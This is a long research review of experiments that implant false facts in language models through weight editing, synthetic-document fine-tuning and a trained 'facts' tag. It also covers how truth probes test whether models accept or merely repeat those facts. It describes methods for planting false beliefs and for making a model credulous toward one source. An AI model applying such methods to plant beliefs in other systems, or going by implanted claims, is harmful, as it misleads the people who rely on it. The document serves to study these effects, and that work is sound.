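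In one version the student copies only the teacher's final answers. In the other it also copies the teacher's written reasoning.

The researchers used three test sets. FictBio contains 38 realistic changes, such as a new prime minister or company headquarters, and most of them give a post to an invented person. MQuAKE-CF replaces true answers with random ones, such as making Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam. Gao and colleagues removed its least plausible edits, such as moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, and kept 341. ReCoE has 3,263 edits, many of them also implausible, and its questions require the model to compare, count or sort things. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions that depend on the new facts.

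| Test set | Trained on answers, tested without reasoning | Trained on answers, tested with reasoning | Trained on reasoning, tested with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FictBio | 93.8% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| MQuAKE-CF | 89.0% | 43.6% | 83.0% |
| ReCoE | 78.9% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

When the student had copied only answers, written reasoning halved its score on MQuAKE-CF but did not lower its score on FictBio. A ceiling effect can't explain this difference, because the MQuAKE-CF score fell by about 2.3 in log-odds, and an equal fall would have cut the FictBio score to 59%.

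Reasoning also lowered the score on direct questions about the MQuAKE-CF edits, from 98.6% to 72.3%. This may account for most of the drop on the harder questions, which depend on between one and four edits. If the model keeps each edit 72.3% of the time, it will keep both edits in a two-edit question 52% of the time and all three in a three-edit question 38% of the time.

One of the failures concerns an edit that made Swedish the official language of Japan. The model was asked for the official language of the country whose citizen wrote *Naruto*. It first named the wrong author, then corrected itself and settled on Japan. It recalled Swedish as Japan's official language and concluded that this should be the answer. Then it stated that the language is really Japanese, and decided to answer "Japanese" unless the question was about a fictional scenario.

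In another case, the model labeled the edit itself "fictional". The edits stated that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to the film director Vishal Bhardwaj and that Bhardwaj was a citizen of Jamaica. When asked for the citizenship of Thaw's partner, the model recalled both edits and arrived at Jamaica. It then wrote that this should be fictional, recalled Thaw's real wife, Evelyn Nesbit, and answered "the United States".

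These are the clearest signs of credibility screening in any of the experiments so far. A weak edit could easily make the model answer "Japanese", but it is less likely to make the model state the edit, draw the right conclusion from it, and then reject that conclusion because it conflicts with reality. The screening must also have happened after the model learned the claim, because the model could not have recalled a claim that was kept out during training. The model also did not copy its doubts from the teacher's reasoning, since in this version it trained only on final answers.

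One reason for caution is that Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the failures they analysed follow this pattern. Another is that the model attributed the claim about Swedish to "the previous context", although the question came with none. About a tenth of the student's training prompts did include the story, so the model may have partly learned the claim as something that users say. The case would then be closer to compartmentalisation, with the model recalling a claim that it had never fully stored as a fact about Japan.

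### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

A model can also lose an edit during reasoning without rejecting it. When Gao and colleagues applied AlphaEdit to the realistic FictBio changes, Qwen3-32B gave the new answer to 96.5% of direct questions without reasoning but only 17.5% with it. On the less plausible MQuAKE-CF edits, the score fell from 97.6% to 35.5%. Implausibility can't be the main cause, because the score fell further on the plausible edits. The direct edit probably tied the new answer to a particular form of question, and the model approached the subject differently when it reasoned.

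O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, show that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. They trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. The model trained on the same statement of each fact repeatedly in one condition, and on 24 varied examples per fact in the other. After the last fact, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts in the first condition and 46% in the second.

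The researchers also measured how much training on each fact raised the log-probability of a standard sentence expressing it, and how much of that gain remained later. In the repeated-statement runs, the model ended up failing every question about a fact in 54 cases. In these cases, the sentence still kept a median of 69% of the gain measured just after training on the fact.

Because log-probability is a logarithmic scale, a sentence can keep 69% of its gain and still become much less probable. Suppose training raises a sentence's log-probability from −40 to −10. If the sentence keeps 69% of this gain, it ends at −19.3. It is then about a billion times more probable than before training, but about 11,000 times less probable than at its peak. The model can therefore retain much of what training added and still be very unlikely to state the fact.

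These failures apparently occurred because facts the model learned later interfered with earlier ones. Of the 327 wrong answers in the 54 cases, 225 contained material from a later fact. Disbelief is a poor explanation, because a model that disbelieved the claim about Zorvathine should have answered from ordinary knowledge of metals, whereas the tested model usually brought in another invented fact.

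O'Neill and colleagues measured only one sentence per fact, and they did not show that the lost facts could be recovered. Part of the retained gain might also come from the model getting used to odd statements of this kind. Still, a wrong answer doesn't show whether training failed to store a fact, the model failed to recall it, or the model recalled and rejected it. To identify rejection, researchers have to read what the model writes before its final answer.

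### Measuring assertion followed by negation

In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count such rejections directly. A second language model flags each response that asserts the new answer, then explicitly denies it and does not return to it. In one flagged response, an edited model wrote that cricket was created in Australia and then that it was actually created in England.

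The researchers used two kinds of prompt. In one, they asked directly about the fact and told the model to think step by step. In the other, they offered the old and new answers as options and asked the model to choose one and discuss the subject, which should make it recall the old knowledge. The self-refutation rate is the share of edits for which at least one response was flagged. It excludes edits that the model never asserted in answer to the direct questions, because counting these failed edits as consistent would lower a method's rate.

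An edit counts toward the rate if even one of its responses is flagged, so the rate can be much higher than the chance that any one response contradicts itself. If each edit gets six responses and each response has a 5% chance of being flagged, the rate will be about 26%.

Existing methods had rates of 14% to 85% on random replacements in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Li and colleagues' method, CODE, lowered the rate to between 4.4% and 11.9%, and to between 1.8% and 5.8% with extra training questions.

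Like Gao and colleagues, they start with a news story, but theirs explains why the old answer stopped being true. In the first stage, a teacher model that can see the story writes several chains of reasoning, and the student trains on the one that best supports the new answer. In the second stage, the student writes its own reasoning without the story, and training moves its prediction for each token closer to the teacher's. If the student starts to reject the new answer, training can correct it at that sentence.

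The next table compares self-refutation rates on two-step reasoning questions for random replacements and for plausible changes in the world. AdaLoRA fine-tunes a low-rank adapter, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit the weights directly.

| Method | Llama, random | Llama, plausible | Qwen, random | Qwen, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 47.3% | 16.4% | 29.2% | 20.1% |
| MEMIT | 24.2% | 6.3% | 29.4% | 9.2% |
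| AlphaEdit | 29.4% | 5.4% | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| CODE | 6.5% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 0.5% |

The models usually contradicted plausible edits less often than implausible ones, as credibility screening predicts. But plausible edits also required a smaller change to the models. Before editing, Llama already gave the new answer to 52% of the two-step questions about plausible changes, and Qwen to 61%, probably because pretraining had included many of the real events. With AlphaEdit, however, Qwen contradicted both kinds of edit about equally often, which neither explanation predicts.

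Removing CODE's story, which explains why a fact changed, gives a closer test of credibility. Without the story, the rate at which models recalled an edit and then rejected it rose from 6.5% to 22.7% in Llama and from 5.8% to 54.4% in Qwen. Qwen still got 71% of the individual reasoning steps right, compared with 89% with the story, so it had learned many of the edits in some form. The explanation apparently made the models much less likely to reject the edits.

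However, the story also changed what the student was trained to imitate. A teacher given only the bare claim may express doubts, which the student can then learn. The screening could therefore have happened when the teacher read its prompt, with training only passing the result on to the student.

Li and colleagues also forced an unedited Qwen model to begin its reply with the false answer. The model went on to contradict itself for 95.6% of the facts, compared with 6.6% when the story was in the prompt. Forcing the answer is closer to the weakest possible edit, because it changes one sentence and leaves all the old knowledge in place, so we should expect the rest of the reply to disagree. Li and colleagues present it as an ideal edit because the model always gives the target answer and its weights are undamaged.

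This control shows that a model can generate a claim and then contradict it without having stored it. That weakens the case for credibility screening in shallow edits, where training may have changed little more than the opening words of an answer. The objection is weaker for Gao and colleagues' model, because nobody supplied the first words of its answer about Japan, and it could use the edits in 89% of multi-step questions without written reasoning.

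### Long reasoning that did not change the answer

Slocum and colleagues found much less rejection when they tested the effect of reasoning on facts implanted with synthetic documents. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, two of them egregious, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways:

- asking for up to 30 steps of thought
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day
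- cutting off or extending its reasoning to reach an exact number of tokens

The model was also told to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other known facts. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief with up to 1,200 tokens of thinking. Beyond that, the model repeated itself. Results were similar on the side-by-side test.

The researchers found that the model switched between the true and false versions of a fact partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did switch, it usually moved from false to true for egregious facts and from true to false for more plausible ones. Credibility screening predicts the first tendency but doesn't explain the second so easily. Differences in edit strength could explain both, because further reasoning would tend to move the model towards whichever version is stronger in its weights.

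A low switching rate does not rule out screening, because a model that rejects the implanted fact before it writes anything will argue for the truth from the start and never switch. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that reasoning training may not teach models to question deeply held beliefs. A model that had learned to do so might produce different results.

### Why Qwen3-32B rejected some edits and kept others

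Both Gao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, so a difference between models can't explain why one group saw frequent reversals and the other saw few. Their training differed in several ways, most obviously in the amount of training data per fact. Each MQuAKE-CF edit came with about 30 training questions and two answers per question, repeated for ten passes. A student model that copied only the answers therefore saw 600 short answers per edit, or perhaps 6,000 tokens. Slocum and colleagues typically used about 20 million tokens per fact. They also implanted facts one at a time, whereas Gao and colleagues put all 341 edits into the same adapter.

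The amount of training could also account for some of the difference between plausible and implausible edits in Gao and colleagues' results. Each FictBio fact had about 55 questions with three answers each, or 1,650 answers over ten passes, nearly three times as many as an MQuAKE-CF edit. But reasoning lowered the score for ReCoE edits by just five points, even though they had only about 250 answers each, so the number of answers can't explain the whole pattern. Plausibility doesn't fully explain it either, since many ReCoE edits were also implausible.

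The format of the training may matter more. A student trained only on final answers gets no practice in defending them. Synthetic documents supply reasons and consequences, and their variety helps a model apply the fact in new settings. The cake model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its training had included thousands of documents that gave reasons to prefer 450°F. The model that recalled Swedish as Japan's language had only a short story to draw on, which appeared in just a tenth of its training prompts.

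This may also explain why reasoning length had different effects. When Llama 3.1 70B reasoned, its MQuAKE-CF score fell by only 6.5 points, from 84.8% to 78.3%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to its shorter reasoning, which gave it fewer chances to recall conflicting knowledge. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, extra reasoning gave the model many such chances but rarely led it to reject the implanted fact. Longer reasoning might therefore undo an edit mainly when the model has better arguments for the old knowledge than for the new.

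The facts also differed. Only two of Slocum and colleagues' six facts were egregious, and a claim about baking is easier to defend than one about the language of Japan. A fair comparison would implant the same facts using both methods.

### Whether a stronger edit would end the rejection

Someone who thinks the edits are too weak can reply that the model rejects a fact only because it needs more training. On this view, the old and new answers compete throughout the reasoning, and the model writes "fictional" when the old one is stronger. Slocum and colleagues' finding that egregious facts kept gaining from additional documents supports this reply. So does Gao and colleagues' finding that training on written reasoning raised their MQuAKE-CF score from 43.6% to 83.0% and their score on direct questions from 72.3% to 97.9%.

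Reasoning is much longer than a final answer, so this training gave the students more text to learn from, but the extra text was not enough by itself. When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare statements of the facts, the teacher still wrote out its reasoning, but filled it with doubts. In one example, it wrote that a claim conflicted with its existing knowledge and that it had to accept the claim because the user said so. Students trained on this reasoning gave the new answer to only 2.2% of direct questions, compared with 97.9% when the teacher had seen stories.

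The student had learned to imitate a teacher that accepted the facts only as instructions, and those instructions were absent at test time. Its rejection of the bare facts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it judged them implausible. More training of this kind could improve the imitation without making the facts more believable to the student.

O'Neill and colleagues' results give another reason to separate the amount of training from its content. Training on a repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently help the model apply the fact or combine it with other knowledge. Training on varied questions and restatements for 192 steps worked much better. These facts were invented and did not contradict a single familiar answer, as a false claim about the language of Japan would. Even so, a stronger edit of the wrong kind might still leave a model able to recite a fact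 without being able to defend it.

An edited model can answer accurately and still contradict itself. Li and colleagues tested CaKE, an editing method that trains on additional multi-step questions. Qwen2.5 7B edited with CaKE answered 80.5% of the three-step questions correctly, but its self-refutation rate was 45.1%. When edited using CODE with extra questions, the same model was slightly less accurate, at 74.5%, but its self-refutation rate was 1.8%. If edit strength alone controlled both outcomes, the more accurate model should also have contradicted itself less.

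The reply could still be right if strengthening an edit means training the model to use the fact when it would otherwise reject it. But such training could work by weakening credibility screening instead of strengthening the fact. In an extreme example, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on short answers to direct questions as their simplest comparison method. The model kept 99.3% of the MQuAKE-CF edits when told to reason, mostly because it had stopped writing any reasoning.

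## Truth probes before and after training on false facts

A model could reject an implanted fact without showing any reversal in its written reasoning. Researchers can look for signs of rejection in its internal activity instead, using classifiers called truth probes. Suppose a model trained on a false cube law of gravity answers "cube", but a probe still classifies the law as false. That would suggest the model had learned to make the claim without accepting it.

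### How a truth probe works

As a language model reads a statement, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 of them per token. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for many true and false statements, usually at the last token, where the model has read the whole statement. The simplest kind, a mass-mean probe, subtracts one average from the other:

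w = μ_T − μ_F

μ_T is the average for the true statements and μ_F the average for the false ones, so w is a direction that points from false to true. For a new statement with activations a, the probe's score is

ŷ = σ(wᵀa)

The product wᵀa is the sum of each number in w times the matching number in a. The S-shaped function from the toy model, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns that sum into a score between 0 and 1.

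Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (1, 2) for true statements and (−1, 2) for false ones. Then w is (2, 0), and the second activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for true and false statements. A new statement with activations (0.5, 3) scores σ(1), or 0.73, so the probe rates it as more likely true than false. Other probes use logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the two groups.

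*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction reliably changes its behaviour, which is some evidence that the model uses that direction. But a probe can fail on statements unlike those it was trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on statements without "not" misclassified almost every negated statement in early layers, although they worked well in middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that whether a model has one depends on how capable it is.

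### Beliefs with extreme starting scores

The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses mass-mean probes to compare Llama 3 models before and after synthetic document fine-tuning. Its author trained a 3B and an 8B model on three of Wang and colleagues' egregious facts, with one pass over the documents and a rank-64 adapter. The author trained the probe on statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The word 'y' means 'and'", and their negations. In the 8B model, it averaged 93.5% accuracy on other simple statements.

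The table gives the probe's score for each implanted fact before and after training. The changes in log-odds are calculated from the rounded scores.

| Fact | Documents | 3B score | Change in log-odds | 8B score | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-baking tips | 40,000 | 0.27 to 0.80 | +2.4 | 0.09 to 0.47 | +2.2 |
| New dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.94 to 0.99 | +1.8 | 0.85 to 0.94 | +1.0 |
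| Mathematics varies by place | 80,000 | 0.68 to 0.89 | +1.3 | 0.40 to 0.94 | +3.2 |

The author also had a language model generate 60 other statements for each fact. Twenty were downstream statements, which the fact would make more likely. For example, if astronomers found a new dwarf planet, schools might update their science curricula. Another 20 negated the downstream statements, and 20 were unrelated controls, such as a claim that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. With three facts and two models, that gave 360 measurements.

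Downstream statements that started with low scores rose the most, and negations that started with high scores fell the most. The Spearman rank correlation between starting score and change, which can range from −1 to 1, averaged −0.67 for downstream statements and −0.39 for negations. Control statements showed no systematic trend. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* concludes that strong priors don't reliably protect important beliefs.

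This is a problem for strict screening, which predicts that belief in the least credible claims should barely move. It is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a low prior probability predicts weak implantation, because they measured where belief ended up, whereas the forum study measured how far it moved. In the 8B model, the cake fact gained 0.38 and the dwarf planet fact only 0.09, yet the cake fact finished far lower.

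### Why extreme scores might move more

Part of the correlation could come from the limits of the scale, regardless of what the model finds credible. A statement that starts at 0.94 can gain at most 0.06, while one that starts at 0.09 can gain up to 0.91. High scores also have more room to fall than low ones.

Another problem is that the change is the final score minus the starting score, so a statement that happened to start high will tend to show a fall. If the scores before and after training were unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the correlation between starting score and change would be about −0.7, which is very close to the figure for downstream statements.

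The control statements weaken this objection, because noise in the probe should have affected them too. But training on a topic might scramble the scores only of statements about that topic. The averages in the 8B model are consistent with this. The average score of downstream statements fell slightly for the cake fact and the dwarf planet, by 0.02 and 0.06, and rose by 0.16 for the mathematics fact. If the model had accepted all three facts and inferred their consequences, all three averages should have risen.

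Training also made the probe separate true from false statements less clearly in general. The test used 40 obviously true or false statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the 8B model, the gap between the average true and false scores shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and fitting a new probe after training didn't restore it. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content may not be the cause.

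This blurring is too small to explain the rise in the cake fact. After cake training, the obviously false statements rose by only 0.02 in the 8B model, while the cake fact rose by 0.38. Blurring could explain a larger share of the average changes in downstream statements and negations, which were mostly smaller.

The probe's starting scores also don't match what people would call plausible. The dwarf planet began at 0.94 in the 3B model despite its "egregious" label, though that label never suited it well. But in both models, mathematics that varies by place also started with a higher score than a hot oven. A probe trained on Spanish vocabulary may not be good at judging such claims, in which case its "priors" are a poor measure of credibility.

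### Comparing the cake and mathematics facts

Under graded discounting, each document should have less effect when the fact is less credible. The dwarf planet fact can't test this, because its score started so close to the maximum that its rise would slow in the toy model anyway. We can roughly compare the other two facts if we treat the probe's scores as probabilities in the toy model.

In the 8B model, moving the cake fact from 0.09 to 0.47 takes 3.0 units of training, and moving the mathematics fact from 0.40 to 0.94 takes 18.2. The mathematics fact had twice as many documents, so each of its documents contributed about three times as much training as each cake document. In the 3B model, the figures are 6.0 and 7.3 units, so each cake document contributed about 1.6 times as much as each mathematics document. If credibility determined how much a model discounts a fact's documents, we would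 expect both models to discount the same fact more. The reversal looks more like noise, or like differences between the document sets that affected the two models differently. It is weak evidence either way, because each fact apparently had only one target statement.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, found a related pattern without using a truth probe. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on false answers to 52 questions, such as Marseille for the capital of France, and compared the probabilities of the true and false answers. The probabilities shifted more for well-known, concrete facts than for specialised or time-specific ones. Credibility screening and a simple version of the weak-edit explanation would both predict the opposite, since well-known facts are the easiest to defend and the most heavily reinforced. However, they chose only believable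 false answers, so they did not test anything like cubic gravity.

Their results also fit the idea that contrary text in the training mixture can cause a plateau. When 10% of the training examples were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When half were false, the rate rose to 27% to 33%. Typically, between a quarter and a third of answers were ambiguous. If we exclude those, the rates are roughly 10% and a little over 40%, close to the toy model's predictions of 10% and 50%.

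### Standard probes on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues probed a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained their standard probes on statements about what kind of thing something is, such as whether Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a company or an artist. For each implanted fact, they then took multiple-choice questions and added either the true or the false answer. They counted the model as believing the implanted fact when the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

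After document training, the probe usually classified the implanted false statements as true and the original true ones as false, except for the most egregious facts. For the more plausible facts, training had therefore changed how the model represented the original truth as well as the new falsehood. The exception for egregious facts fits both explanations. The model should represent the cube law as false if it screens the claim out, or if training was too weak to move the claim across the probe's boundary.

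Standard probes also gave high scores to models that had only been given a persuasive system prompt. Those models' weights were unchanged and they often abandoned the facts when challenged, so the probes are a poor test of lasting belief. A probe may be measuring what the model treats as true in the current conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers fitted a probe after the model's first answer, froze it, and applied it again after the user's next message. The readings moved with the answer the model kept, even though there was no training in between.

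The probe was more informative when Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had been fine-tuned on something false. Under this pressure, probe scores fell more for prompted models than for models trained on documents. The probe probably works less well on statements presented as ordinary chat exchanges than on multiple-choice answers. In the chat format, it often classified false statements as true even in the untrained model.

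### Adversarial probes

Researchers train a standard probe to find a general truth direction, then measure where implanted facts fall along it. Slocum and colleagues instead train adversarial probes on data that includes implanted facts with the correct labels, to find any direction that classifies implanted falsehoods as false and true statements as true. These probes are therefore less likely to mistake an implanted falsehood for a truth.

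The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and also included 20 facts in the test that they had not implanted. A probe that uses thousands of activations can easily separate the statements it was trained on, so they trained each probe on 59 facts and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

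The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the events set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. They could not distinguish the most plausible implanted facts from genuine knowledge, while the model's representations of subtle and egregious facts still contained some trace of their falsehood or origin.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that when probes classify implanted facts accurately, the model may "know" that the facts are false even if its answers don't show it. On that reading, the adversarial results look like evidence of screening: the model has stored the implausible facts but represents them as false. But a weak edit could also produce these results. If training only partly overcomes what a model knows about gravity, that knowledge still contradicts the cube law, and a probe could learn to detect the contradiction.

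### Distinguishable without being disbelieved

An adversarial probe can also succeed without detecting disbelief. A model could accept an implanted fact while its activations still contain information about how it learned the fact, much as people can believe a news story and still remember that it surprised them.

Slocum and colleagues found that the training documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the trained models often revealed the implanted fact. A probe could therefore have separated facts that the documents present as surprising from facts that they present as normal.

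To see what the probe had picked up, the researchers broke down a similar probe with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that often have a recognisable meaning. Some of the strongest features were ones a truth probe should use, such as one for conspiracy theories and one for false claims about geography and history. Others responded to things being normal, traditional or cautious, and pushed the probe towards "true". The researchers suspect that the probe was relying on the surprised tone of the documents.

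The implanted true facts were supposed to prevent such shortcuts, but they might not have prevented this one. Writers have less reason to call a true fact shocking, so the documents about true facts may have differed in tone from those about false ones. Training does leave traces that a probe can use. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training data, the probe became better at catching the pre-cutoff falsehoods, presumably because it could now use signs of synthetic training as well as falsehood.

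One feature that is harder to dismiss responds to impossible "what if" questions, such as what would happen if someone tried to hit a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. It pushed the probe towards "false", so the model may represent some implanted facts a little like hypotheticals, as Hunter's dog owner did with flying dogs. But this was only the fourteenth-strongest feature in the probe, and the analysis doesn't show which facts activated it. Comparing the cake and gravity facts would be more useful, because both are egregious but only one was difficult to implant.

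### Probes as a test of pretending

Probes might still help tell whether a model has accepted a claim or is only playing a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then measured how the models represented false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether. On their scale, 0 is the average probe reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

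The table compares three kinds of training in Llama 3.3 70B. The last row shows results for a model trained on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave harmfully far beyond medicine. The probe result in that row is for false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, and the row's other results cover a wider range of false claims.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
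|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on 300 answers, the model spoke fluently in character, but its probe readings hardly changed and it usually gave up the figure's false beliefs when challenged. If synthetic documents only taught a model to play a role, we might expect similarly small changes in probe readings. But Slocum and colleagues' standard probes classified many implanted facts as true. This is some evidence against compartmentalisation for plausible facts, but weaker evidence about the egregious ones that the probes still classified as false.

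The comparison is weakened by the different results that prompting gave in the two studies. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted the model to play a character, which barely changed the probe's output, whereas Slocum and colleagues used prompts containing arguments for a false fact, which changed it a lot. Perhaps a persuasive prompt changes what the model treats as established, while a character prompt only changes which character it speaks as. The two groups also built their probes and test statements differently.

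Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a probe might track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, instead of whether the model believes it. This matters for implanted facts because document training makes statements of the fact more likely by design. The score from a probe that tracked likelihood would therefore rise even if the model had learned that the documents were fiction.

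Training can also rotate the truth direction, so that a probe fitted beforehand no longer matches it. After intensive character training as a historical figure, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged only 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Measured with a new probe, the model seemed to have lost some confidence in modern truths that the figure would have rejected. The old probe didn't show this loss, even though the model denied such truths more often in conversation. In the forum study of Llama 3, the similarity stayed above 0.8, so rotation is less likely to explain its results.

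Even a well-fitted probe predicts behaviour only weakly. Models trained on 300 answers had about a 7% chance of defending a statement under challenge if its probe score was one standard deviation below average, and a 27% chance if it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21, so the probe score leaves most of the variation in what a model will defend unexplained.

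## A model trained to accept any fact placed in a tag

In the experiments so far, researchers trained or edited a model on each fact they wanted it to accept. Sutradhar and Roger wanted to avoid a separate training run for every false fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, they trained a single model on documents about many facts, then tested whether it would accept a new one stated in its prompt. Their results also bear on why facts resist implantation, because the model was not trained on the new fact, so such training can't explain any drop in resistance to it.

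### Learning to rely on the tag

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,280 false facts in 31 subject areas, divided equally among Slocum and colleagues' four categories. Other Claude models then wrote up to 500 documents about each fact. Each training example was a system prompt stating one fact inside a "facts" tag, followed by a document that treated the fact as true. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to predict the document but not the tag. They trained their main model on about 500,000 documents covering 1,025 facts.

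This could teach the model a general habit of relying on the tag. Like Tan and colleagues' system prompts, the tag makes the text that follows less surprising, so the model can predict the document without storing the fact. The habit helps with every document, while storing one fact helps with only a few hundred.

Sutradhar and Roger tried three learning rates. All three raised belief equally when the fact was in the tag, but the two higher rates also made the model believe the fact when the tag was absent, so they chose the lowest. They added documents about true facts to keep the model from learning to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant, with answers written by the original model.

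The comparison used 25 models, each trained in the usual way on 10,000 untagged documents about a different fact. None of these 25 facts appeared in the tag-trained model's training data, but it received each one in its tag at test time.

### Belief in unseen facts

In a second series of models, belief rose with the number of training facts. On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

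If we exclude answers that mention the tag or the prompt as their source, belief falls to about 54% with 100 facts and 76% with 4,000. With or without those answers, most of the rise in log-odds came from the first 100 facts. By the headline figures, those facts added 2.9 and the next 9,900 added 1.2.

Each fact in this series came with 100 documents, so the total grew from 10,000 documents to a million. The rise in belief might therefore be due to more training rather than more facts. In a smaller experiment, Sutradhar and Roger kept the number of facts at 40 and increased the documents per fact from one to 500. Belief on the stricter count rose from 21% to 32%. The largest of these runs used 20,000 documents, twice as many as the run with 100 facts, but produced much less belief. The comparison is rough because the test facts and training mixtures differed, but it suggests that the number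 of distinct facts matters more than the number of documents.

This result is hard to explain with the simplest version of insufficient edit strength, in which each fact resists implantation because of its own distance from what the model learned in pretraining. Training on other facts should do little to reduce that distance. In the additive equation, the prior b of an unseen fact should stay about the same, while the weight γ that the model gives to a tagged statement rises. The model therefore seems to accept a fact partly because of a general disposition towards its source, which it can learn from some facts and apply to others.

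The training might instead have made the model credulous about everything. Sutradhar and Roger checked this with Nutter and colleagues' test of real and made-up entities. On average, the original model gave invented entities a 0.8% probability of being real, the tag-trained model 11.6%, and the single-fact models 34.3%. Tag training did make the model more credulous in general, but far less than ordinary document training did, and too little to explain the rise in belief.

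The model might also have learned to recognise the style of facts that Claude writes. To test this, the researchers used 50 false claims from two public datasets, all of which the original model rejected. One claim was that the actor Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet. Belief without citing the prompt rose from about 16% with 100 training facts to 60% with 4,000. It started much lower than belief in the Claude-written facts, so style probably mattered at first. But over the same range it rose about twice as much in log-odds as belief in the Claude-written facts, which would not have happened if the model had only learned the style.

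Penman produced the opposite disposition in the same model, Qwen3-8B, using a module that makes a model learn documents as fiction. The module was trained on about 4,000 invented subjects, plus four larger sets of documents. When Penman used it on documents about new subjects, the model treated the claims as fictional 89% of the time for a set of invented novelists and 94% for a mixed set. Ordinary training on the same documents rarely had that effect. A trained tendency to accept claims or to treat them as fiction can therefore carry over to new material.

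Penman's module acts during training, and the dispute about implanted facts is mostly about training. Sutradhar and Roger instead changed how a model treats a statement in its prompt. They did not test whether the tag-trained model would also learn the cube law of gravity more easily from ordinary, untagged documents. Their result shows that researchers can make a model accept statements from one source more readily, but the cube law may have resisted implantation for some reason other than distrust of its source.

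### Two categories that fell short

On questions about a fact's consequences and on rough estimates, the tag-trained model used egregious, subtle and pre-cutoff facts nearly as often as the single-fact models did. The gap widened when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, the question assumed the true fact, for example by asking for the best ferry routes to see New York's skyline when the tag placed the city in the Himalayas. In another, the user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. Egregious facts held up poorly under this push-back, so training the model to accept tagged facts in general did not remove the effect of plausibility.

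The model also did poorly on facts about events after its knowledge cutoff, scoring below the single-fact models on every test. Pretraining could not have taught it anything about these events, so a strong rival answer can't explain the low scores. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model attributes such a fact to its prompt because it has no knowledge of the event. An answer that attributes the fact to the prompt counts as a failure even if the model fully accepts the fact.

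Refusals may have contributed too. Slocum and colleagues found that models often declined open questions about such events, saying the events came after the cutoff. The untrained model declined about half the time, and models trained on the documents declined 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues left refusals out of their belief rates, while Sutradhar and Roger divided by all the questions they asked, including any the model refused.

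Some of the after-cutoff facts were also very implausible. One announced a new fundamental force that acts only on particles moving faster than 90% of the speed of light. No report of the event could contradict this, but much of physics does. The category therefore shows that a low belief rate can have causes other than implausibility, but it does not cleanly measure how often a model believes a fact that nothing contradicts.

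### Obeying the tag

The main objection to reading these results as belief is that the model may have learned to continue as though any tagged statement were true, whatever it had stored about the subject. It could have learned this habit because every training document agreed with the tag before it. Training on more facts would make the habit more reliable, and it would work for unseen facts without any change in which claims the model rates as credible.

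Sutradhar and Roger describe most of the larger Qwen3.6-27B's belief as "tag-following", meaning that the model accepts a fact because it is in the tag. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the model acted on about 90% of unseen facts, but its rate of doing so without citing the prompt was at most 20%. The smaller model showed signs of the same behavior. When the researchers replaced the sentence in the tag with a news article or policy document stating the same fact, its belief rate without citing the prompt fell from 77% to about 40%.

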